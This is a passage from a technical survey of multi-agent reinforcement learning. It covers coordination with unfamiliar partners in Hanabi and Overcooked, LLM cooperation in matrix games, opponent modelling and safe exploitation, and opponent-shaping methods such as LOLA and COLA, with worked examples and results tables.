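1. Fix a starting policy that acts at random.
2. Train a new policy. When an agent works out what the past implies about hidden facts, it assumes the players' earlier actions came from the starting policy. When it estimates future rewards, it assumes everyone will follow the new policy.
3. Use the result as the starting policy for another level of training, and repeat.

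At level 1, Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, so he learns nothing about the animal from it. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so Bob stops and earns 0.5. For Alice, using the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game 1 and removing the wall 5, so she removes the wall.

In Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), the level 1 agent learns a grounded policy, which relies on the literal content of hints. It plays a much higher share of cards whose colour and number it knows, but it also prefers hints that are likely to reveal a playable card. The level 2 agent assumes that its partner does this, so it can infer that a hinted card is probably playable before it knows everything about the card. This convention follows from the rules of the game and the previous level instead of from chance, so separate laboratories should reach similar conventions if they use the same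 starting policy and number of levels.

The method can also make agents too cautious. Hayler and colleagues point out that agents that treat past actions as random will ignore any convention they have established with their partner during the game.

### Training with varied partners

Other-play and off-belief learning change what a single policy learns. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead changes the partners that the agent trains with:

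1. Train several self-play agents from different random seeds, so that they develop different conventions.
2. Save each agent at several points in its training. The early versions stand in for less skilled partners.
3. Freeze all of these versions and train a new agent to earn as much as it can with partners chosen from them.

Suppose the button game lasts ten rounds, and half of the frozen partners always press A while the other half always press B. The new agent can guess in the first round and then copy the partner's last press, averaging 9.5 points out of 10. A self-play agent that always presses A would average only 5 with the same partners. However, if two of these copying agents meet and start with different buttons, they swap buttons every round and score 0. Training with frozen partners does not prepare an agent for a partner that is also adapting.

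In Overcooked, Strouse found that agents trained with fictitious co-play scored significantly higher with both new agents and people than agents trained through self-play, population training or play with an imitation of human players. People also strongly preferred them as partners.

Fictitious co-play assumes that the frozen partners resemble the real ones, but self-play agents all pursue the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every self-play agent makes onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts making tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent ruins the plan. To prepare the agent for this person, the frozen partners would have to include some that prefer tomatoes, even though that preference lowers the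 score.

Designers can also create variety by training each new convention to work well with itself but badly with the earlier ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with people in Overcooked. CoMeDi was the only method in the comparison to beat the average score of expert human partners, 3.25. A program can also estimate its partner's skill as they play. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) added this ability to an AlphaZero-style method.

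### Training in varied environments

*Cross-environment Cooperation* keeps ordinary self-play, in which the learner's only partner is a copy of itself, but changes the task in every game. In its simplest test, two agents on a grid must reach two different green squares. On a fixed grid, one run may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another run learns the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every game, neither rule keeps working, so the agents have to learn a more general one, such as heading for the square that the partner is leaving free.

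Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, where an ideal partner would score 0.955. They did better than self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had trained on that grid.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. They compared agents trained across many kitchens with agents trained on single kitchens using either fictitious co-play or E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. The agents trained on single kitchens scored 0 with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens. Even in the five standard kitchens, the agents trained across many kitchens did better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents trained in those five.

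In a study with 80 participants and two kitchens, the new method scored higher than self-play and fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. Participants still rated the new method the best partner, and it bumped into them least often. The researchers suggest that it lost points partly because it stepped aside and adapted to people who were playing badly.

This approach requires a way to generate many solvable versions of the task. Extra training in one kitchen improved performance with unfamiliar partners there but reduced it in new kitchens.

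### A common test with human-like partners

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate human play in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site. They then improved these networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, much like the human anchor in Diplomacy. Other researchers can test their agents against the stand-ins online but cannot download them and get only 3,079 human games to train on.

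The table shows average scores with the stand-ins. A third wrong play counts as 0 for the whole game.

| Method | Two players | Three players | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested | A shared starting policy |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 19.41 | 11.89 | Recorded human games |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 | Frozen partners that resemble the real ones |
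| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 | A list of the game's symmetries |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 | Recorded human games |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 | A partner that is a copy |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the site's conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 | A written account of the conventions |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 | Recorded human games |

Off-belief learning used no human games, yet it came close to the 22.76 that the two-player stand-ins averaged when paired with themselves. Its level 4 policy may do well because people's conventions also tend to build on the literal meaning of hints. Other-play often did well but sometimes failed completely, so its median two-player score of 19 was far above its average of 13.91.

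Fictitious co-play did worse in Hanabi than its Overcooked results would suggest. Dizdarević and colleagues trained its population from 36 random seeds and saved four versions of each agent. Agents can match the five colours to the five card positions in 120 ways, even before they give meanings to number hints, so 36 runs can cover only a small part of the possibilities. In Overcooked, an agent can also see where its partner is going and adjust.

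More human data helps a great deal. The best response to an imitation policy scored 19.41 when the policy learned from the small public set of games and 22.59 when it learned from the full set. Some of the comparisons are less certain because DeepSeek-R1, a language model not trained on Hanabi, played only 100 games instead of 1,000, and Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one fictitious co-play agent. The stand-ins for human partners also learned from players who follow one family of conventions, so a high score does not show that an agent would do well with beginners.

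A test with real people supports the value of human data. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two AI agents with human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The agents and experts all played with human testers they did not know, under random usernames, and the agents waited before acting so that their speed would not reveal them. One agent had learned a best response to an imitation policy, and the other added search anchored to human play. Both scored higher than the experts. The paper cautions that experienced players mostly play with people they know and rarely play the standard two-player game, so the setting was unfamiliar to the experts too.

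### Copies of one language model

Language models have an advantage over agents that learn a game from scratch because they all learned from human text and can use the meaning of words to coordinate. People do the same. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark, which game theorists call a focal point. An other-play agent that ignores labels cannot tell apart meeting places with the same payoff.

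*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Thirteen models played one-round games against copies of themselves, knowing only the payoffs and that the other player was the same model. A score of 1 means the pair reached the best joint outcome, 0 means it did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 means it reached the worst joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

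In one of the games, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. A match gives 3 to the player who prefers that option and 2 to the other, and a mismatch gives both players 0. If both randomise according to the symmetric equilibrium, each averages 1.2. Two copies of a model that both choose option A get 3 and 2, so both do better than they would by randomising.

Identical reasoning hurts players when they must choose different actions. Several of the smaller, openly available models scored below −0.5 in these games because both copies tended to make the same choice. In games with four to six agents in two teams and three actions, almost all models scored below the equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test Gemini and GPT in the team games because of cost.

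All of these are self-play scores, so they are weak evidence of how a model will do when paired with a different one. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models in Cat & Dog, the average score was well below the safe 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", each treating its own arbitrary code as the obvious one.

Copies of one model did not reliably do better in this game. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was the same model, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. This is consistent with Sinishaw and colleagues' results. Copies can match in a simple game by having the same bias towards option A, but that is not enough in Cat & Dog, where they play different roles and need to share a code.

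More capable models are not consistently better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often when they reason for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2. Short written instructions helped more. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and pairs of different models then consistently removed the wall and earned 5. As with other-play, this works only if separate developers agree to use the same method, in this case the same instructions. The instructions also made the models too cautious in games where partners have to build a convention as they play.

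Cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma differs from coordination because each player is tempted to defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 16 models, mostly smaller ones, play against copies of themselves and one another. For most of them, the average rate of cooperation with other models was roughly at or below the rate with their own copies. A company that tests its agent only against copies is therefore likely to overestimate how much cooperation it will see in use.

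An uncooperative partner can lead an otherwise cooperative agent to defect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with four open models that answered without reasoning first. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round with their own copies and with one another, although two different companies had trained them. When any of the three played Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects, both players ended up defecting.

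The larger models' cooperation depended on the prompt's wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disguised the dilemma and renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the three models' cooperation with their own copies fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%.

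## Modelling other agents

An agent whose partner or opponent is not a copy of itself can use opponent modelling, which means estimating what the other agent wants, believes or will do, and acting on the estimate. The name comes from early research on competitive games such as chess, but the methods also apply to partners.

### The model AlphaGo already has

AlphaGo also models its opponent. In each simulation, its search uses its own network to choose the opponent's replies, so it assumes that the opponent plays as it does. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) similarly describes how the minimax search of classic chess programs models the opponent as a player who evaluates every position exactly as the program does, but with the sign reversed.

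In Go, a program can safely assume that its opponent plays as it would, as long as its search is accurate. Because the players' interests are exactly opposed, a move worth 0.2 against the best reply is worth at least 0.2 against any other. When interests are shared, a wrong prediction can greatly reduce an agent's payoff. In the climbing game, an agent that plays A because a copy of itself would also play A gets −30 instead of 11 if its partner plays B.

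The adversary that beat KataGo shows how much an accurate model can help, since its search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. Most agents cannot query another agent's network and must build a model from what they observe.

### Predicting actions from past play

In the simplest approach, used in fictitious play, an agent counts the other agent's past actions and assumes it will keep choosing them at the same rates. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a version of joint-action learning for games with many states, in which the agent keeps separate counts for each state. Two agents using this method in a small foraging task found the best joint policy after about 500,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for independent Q-learners.

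A plain count of an opponent's moves misses patterns over time. An opponent in matching pennies who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, so an agent that relies on the count finds nothing to exploit. An agent that counts what follows heads and what follows tails can predict every move.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of rounds considered. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so the last five rounds have $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible histories, almost none of which would occur in a 300-round match. Neural networks and other compact models reduce the problem by generalising between similar histories. Starting from a sensible guess about the opponent also helps. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm that first assumes its opponent plays an equilibrium policy, then shifts its predictions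 towards the opponent's observed habits.

### Inferring which type of opponent one faces

An agent can learn faster if it starts with a list of possible opponents and only has to work out which one it is facing. Each possible opponent, called a type, is a complete policy. Designers can write the types by hand or take them from earlier games.

Suppose a learner plays matching pennies as the player who wins when the coins match. Its opponent is either balanced, playing heads half the time, or biased, playing heads 80% of the time. The learner considers the two types equally likely, then sees four heads and one tails in five rounds. A balanced opponent produces that sequence with probability $0.5^5 = 0.031$ and a biased one with probability $0.8^4 \times 0.2 = 0.082$. By Bayes' rule,

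$$P(\text{biased}) = \frac{0.082}{0.082 + 0.031} \approx 0.72$$

Always playing heads earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ a round against the biased type and 0 against the balanced type. The learner therefore expects to earn about $0.72 \times 0.6 = 0.43$ a round after only five observations.

The learner can also choose actions that reveal the other agent's type, but doing so may change how that agent behaves. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, counting each year in prison as −1. The partner is equally likely to always cooperate or to follow Grim, the rule of cooperating until the learner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game.

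Defecting in the first round reveals which partner the learner faces. It scores a total of 0 against the unconditional cooperator but $0 + 9 \times (-3) = -27$ against Grim, for an average of −13.5. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting only in the last scores −9 against either partner. Defecting in the first round is therefore worthwhile only if the learner already thinks the partner is more than two thirds likely to be the unconditional cooperator.

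### Reasoning about what the other believes

Another agent's choice may depend on what it expects the learner to do. With recursive reasoning, the learner accounts for this by simulating the other agent's reasoning, including its model of the learner, to a fixed depth.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a level-0 player always plays rock out of habit. A level-1 player expects rock and plays paper, a level-2 player expects paper and plays scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and plays rock. Each level beats the one below it, but the level-2 player loses to the level-0 player, so reasoning too deeply can be as bad as not reasoning deeply enough. A Nash equilibrium avoids the question of depth because each policy is a best response to the other.

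According to Albrecht and Stone, Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to a large set of human games and estimated an average reasoning depth of 1.5. De Weerd and colleagues found that artificial agents gained little from reasoning beyond level 2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. An agent that considers three possible models of the other player at each of four levels has 81 chains of reasoning to follow.

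The same kind of reasoning applies to beliefs about facts. A robot that has moved a cup should realise that its partner, who was in another room, still expects to find the cup in its old place. Psychologists call the ability to track what others know, believe and intend "theory of mind".

### Adapting without an explicit model

An agent can also adapt to another agent without predicting anything about it. Its policy takes the interaction history as input, usually through a neural network with memory, and learns which actions work well after which histories by training against many different opponents. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling. The button-pressing agent in the previous section, which copies its partner's last press, is a simple example.

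If designers trained such a network on matching pennies, with half of its matches against the balanced type and half against the biased type, the best policy it could learn would play heads after seeing four heads in five rounds, which is also the choice that follows from Bayes' rule. The mix of training opponents acts as the prior, although nobody has written down a list of types. As with a written list, the network may do badly against kinds of opponent that were left out, since training does little to prepare it for them.

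### Exploiting an opponent and staying safe

Now suppose the matching-pennies opponent is neither type. It played heads in four of five rounds to mislead the learner, and once the learner starts always playing heads, it switches to tails and wins every round. If the learner played each side half the time while gathering evidence, favouring heads did not lower the opponent's average payoff in those rounds.

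Updating its beliefs does not stop the learner from losing. After five tails in a row, Bayes' rule gives the balanced type a probability of 97%. Heads and tails both earn 0 against that type, so the remaining 3% chance of a biased opponent makes heads look slightly better. The learner therefore keeps playing heads, expecting to gain about 0.016 a round, and loses 1 a round for as long as the opponent keeps playing tails.

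Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another, as Albrecht and Stone point out, so it cannot reveal that all of them are wrong. A statistical test of each type can detect this. A balanced opponent would play five tails in a row only 3% of the time and a biased one 0.03% of the time, so after losing five points the learner could reject both types and go back to playing each side half the time.

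It could also limit the damage in advance by exploiting its opponent only part of the time. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses mixtures of a safe policy and a best response, and compares the opportunity they miss when the beliefs are right with the risk they run when the beliefs are wrong. In matching pennies, the learner can miss less of the opportunity only by taking more risk:

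| How often the learner plays heads on purpose (otherwise it picks a side at random) | Average if its beliefs are right | Average against an opponent who always plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 25% of rounds | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| 50% of rounds | 0.22 | −0.50 |
| Every round | 0.43 | −1 |

Other games allow a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and limiting losses. The rock-paper-scissors player in the first section chose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.4 a round against that player, but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third earns 0.27 against the original player, two thirds as much, and limits the average loss against any opponent to 0.33 a round, one third as much.

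Restricted Nash response, a method that *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes, finds compromises like this one. It calculates the learner's best policy on the assumption that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays a best response to the learner. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that policy is the equilibrium when $p$ is below 56%, the two-thirds mix when $p$ is between 56% and 83%, and always paper when $p$ is higher. In suitable cases, the method makes a policy much less exploitable while giving up only a little profit.

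*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) applies the idea to repeated play in games small enough to solve. Its agents calculate exactly how much each candidate policy could lose to the best possible opponent, and between hands they adjust how much loss they will accept.

In some repeated games, an agent can exploit its opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Some mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand in poker, lose money even to an equilibrium player who doesn't try to punish them. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that Ganzfried and Sandholm developed methods that rely on these "gifts". An agent can risk its gains from gifts to exploit its opponent and still expect at least the value of the game overall. Matching pennies has no gifts, because a player who shows each side half the time averages 0 whatever the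 opponent does.

Poker players constantly face this trade-off, because an equilibrium policy wins less money from a weak player than an exploitative one. Brown told Latent Space that developers of poker programs have chosen the equilibrium policy. Albrecht and colleagues report the same trade-off in a simplified soccer game, where minimax-Q learned a robust policy but independent Q-learning did better against a particular hand-written opponent.

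*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em in blocks of 100. It instructed them to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. To make those habits easier to spot, it let each model read the full history of the block, including both players' private cards from every finished hand.

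GPT-5.2 won the most, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and had a winning record against all nine opponents. Grok 4 came third with 27.1, although it had a winning record against only three. Most of its profit came from large wins in favourable pairings, such as the one with GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of matches. Successful exploitation would produce this pattern, but a strong player who never adapts also wins more from weak opponents. The rankings do not show which explanation is right, because they do not compare models with and without the history.

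### Built in, or learned with scale

Researchers have long disagreed about whether agents need a dedicated component for modelling others. Brown used to think they did, because other agents have motives and are unpredictable in ways the rest of the environment is not. By the 2025 interview, Brown thought that models develop theory of mind on their own once scaling makes them capable enough, so designers don't need to build it in.

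Explicit models still have practical advantages. Albrecht and Stone note that people can inspect them and that different planning methods can use the same model. An agent that models others implicitly learns to predict and act in a single process, so it may learn to track only what matters for its decisions.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Brown's newer view. It compared how language models and 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against programs with fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The models had no separate opponent-modelling component. An earlier study by other researchers, using ten-round games, found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no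 better than chance and that GPT-4 did worse than people.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, then found short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracked longer patterns. These programs describe behaviour and may not match what happens inside the models, but they suggest that the models tracked their opponents in some form.

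*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) supports the other side. It tested a language-model agent against the same kind of rock-paper-scissors opponents. The agent had an added theory-of-mind component that proposes hypotheses about the opponent's strategy. Like people, it adapted to simple opponents and failed against complex ones. The language model without the component did not show this pattern.

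The agent's main difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. Given an accurate description of the opponent's strategy, it played close to the best possible level against all but the most complex opponent. Generating more hypotheses of the same kind did not help, and the agent improved only when it was made to consider new kinds. The matching-pennies learner had the same problem, since it could not arrive at a type that was not on its list, however much evidence it saw.

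The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one measured how well models play and the other examined what it takes to reproduce human play. Together they suggest that strong models can learn to track simple opponents without a special component, but that an explicit step for generating hypotheses can help when the model would otherwise miss the right hypothesis.

### Changed opponents and partners' knowledge

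Rock-paper-scissors against a fixed program is an easy test of adaptation, because the pattern never changes. All the models in Wang and colleagues' study did worse against programs that learned to predict the player's moves. In the programs fitted to their play, both the models and people acted as if their opponent was not modelling them, which corresponds to level 1 in recursive reasoning.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) changed the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They report in a table that the best model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust and people needed 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. Because of this inconsistency, and because only ten people took part, the experiment does not settle whether models or people adapt faster.

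Adapting to a partner often requires knowing what the partner knows. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with teams of language-model agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, may be confined to certain rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may need to tell another that a bowl is on the table in a room the other cannot enter. The tests include only tasks that the agents could complete when every agent had all the information.

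On a set of hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini Pro succeeded in 6.7% of attempts but correctly answered 63.3% of direct questions about what another agent knew or believed. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report a partner's knowledge without using it. They attribute 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as withholding information or ignoring a partner's limits.

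The size of that gap depends partly on how the hard tasks were built. A program generated them mainly from examples that earlier models had failed, so low success rates were likely. On the standard set, which used somewhat fewer of these examples, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of attempts and answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. Answering questions about a partner and acting on the partner's knowledge are therefore separate skills, and neither is always harder.

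Agents also have to adapt to partners with different goals. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which entrants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory, without knowing which situations or partners their agents would meet. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm, tasks that require changing what others do as well as predicting it.

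## Opponent shaping: influencing how others learn

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn, whereas opponent modelling means predicting what that agent will do. Shaping is possible because a learning agent's future behaviour depends partly on how others treat it now. For example, a shop that matches every price cut by the shop across the street teaches its competitor that cutting prices does not win customers. Despite the name, the agent being shaped can also be a partner.

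An agent shapes a rival's learning when it takes into account how its own policy affects the rival's next policy update, and looks for a policy that makes that update favourable to itself. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this method with earlier work by Zhang and Lesser, in which an agent predicts the rival's next update, takes it as given, and plays a best response to the result.

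### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Most research on shaping uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated many times with the same partner. As in the earlier tit-for-tat example, the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, but repetition lets the partner respond in later rounds.

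Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, and each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Always cooperating earns 3 every round, for a total of $3/(1-\gamma)$. Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating is better when

$$3 > 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Cooperation also has to beat alternating between defecting and cooperating, which was the best reply to tit-for-tat in the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.6$:

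| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

Garrido-Merchán finds that cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat only when $\gamma$ is at least 2/3, because tit-for-tat punishes each defection for only one round. Against Grim, which defects forever after a single defection, a $\gamma$ of 1/2 is enough.

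Patient players can therefore sustain cooperation, but also many other outcomes. The folk theorem, a classic result on repeated games, implies that sufficiently patient players with a shared source of randomness have an equilibrium in which both earn 3 a round, and another in which one earns 4.3 and the other 1.01. Always defecting is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on how they learn, how much they remember and how patient they are.

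Independent learners usually reach mutual defection, even when their policies can represent tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues gave each player five adjustable probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Early in training, a partner with random probabilities barely responds to how the learner treats it. If the partner cooperates half the time, the learner averages 3 a round by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating, so both players learn to defect. Once both always defect, a player who switches to cooperation alone earns 0 instead of 1.

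### Looking one learning step ahead

The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, LOLA, adds the opponent's next learning step to the agent's objective. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two players' policy parameters, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected total rewards. A naive learner is one that treats the other player as fixed and moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own reward. If player 2 is naive and has step size $\eta$, its next update is

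$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\nabla_{\theta^2}$ stands for the slope with respect to player 2's parameters. A naive player 1 would try to increase $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA player 1 tries to increase its reward after player 2 has learned, which for a small update is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

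The crucial step, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also stresses, is to treat $\Delta\theta^2$ as a function of $\theta^1$. Foerster and colleagues take the slope with respect to $\theta^1$, ignoring for simplicity that $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ also depends on $\theta^1$. With player 1's own step size $\delta$, the update is

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

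The first term is the naive update. The second is the shaping term, a product of two factors. $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how player 1's value changes with player 2's parameters. $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the direction of player 2's update.

A small example shows how this produces reciprocity. Let player 2 cooperate with probability $q$ in every round, whatever has happened. Player 1 cooperates with probability $a$ if player 2 cooperated in the last round and with probability $b$ if it defected, so its overall rate of cooperation is $r = qa + (1-q)b$. With the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0, the players' average rewards per round are

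$$V^1 = 1 + 4q - r - qr, \qquad V^2 = 1 + 4r - q - qr$$

Start with $q = a = b = 1/2$. Player 1 ignores what player 2 does, so player 2 gains by cooperating less: the slope of $V^2$ with respect to $q$ is −1.5. The slope of $V^1$ with respect to $q$ is 3.5, so player 1 would benefit a great deal if player 2 cooperated more. Raising $a$ makes cooperation more attractive to player 2 (its slope rises by 3 per unit), while raising $b$ makes it less attractive (its slope falls by 4 per unit). If player 2's step size is 0.1, player 1's two parameters get these pushes:

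| Player 1's parameter | Naive term | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, cooperation after cooperation | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = 1.05 | 0.30 |
| $b$, cooperation after defection | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3.5 × (−4) = −1.40 | −2.15 |

A naive player 1 lowers both probabilities and ends up always defecting. A LOLA player 1 raises $a$ and lowers $b$, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If it gets there while $q$ is still 1/2, the slope of player 2's reward becomes +2, and player 2 learns to cooperate.

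Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs in which each player could remember the last round. They used different payoffs, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the other. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. Naive pairs played tit-for-tat with probability 20.8% and LOLA pairs with probability 81%. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than naive learners did against each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

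### What LOLA has to know

The shaping term contains $V^2$ and $\theta^2$, so a LOLA agent needs its opponent's payoffs, parameters and learning rule. Because LOLA uses the opponent's payoffs, it is not an uncoupled rule, and Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not cover it. However, few rivals would supply the information it needs.

Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimate the opponent's parameters from its actions. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

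LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, although the benefits of a reputation for reciprocity may take many steps to appear. It is inconsistent when both players use it, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped.

One response is to assume that the opponent also uses LOLA, which gives second-order LOLA, and then to repeat the step for higher orders. The resulting updates do not always converge. In one simple game, Willi and colleagues measured the mismatch between the updates that players assume and the updates they make. When each player assumed that the other's step size was 0.1, the mismatch fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 for sixth-order LOLA. When the assumed step size was 1, it grew from 128 to 131,072 over the same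 orders.

Their method, COLA, trains neural networks to produce updates for both players that are consistent with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA found policies with nearly the best possible total payoff, but it did not find tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent updates can still push players away from stable fixed points, which are roughly the outcomes where ordinary learning would settle. Removing the inconsistency in LOLA's updates is therefore not enough to fix this fault, which earlier researchers had suggested was caused by the inconsistency.

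### Longer horizons and simpler updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), or M-FOS, avoids differentiating through the opponent's learning. It treats shaping as a higher-level game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode, the reward is what that policy earns, and the opponent learns between moves. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can then learn to choose policies that do well over many of the opponent's updates, without a formula for how the opponent learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced a version in which a single network with memory both plays the game and does the shaping.

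Advantage Alignment keeps a formula but makes it much simpler. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action in the same situation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the advantage that ordinary training uses with a modified one, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes for any number of agents:

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t$$

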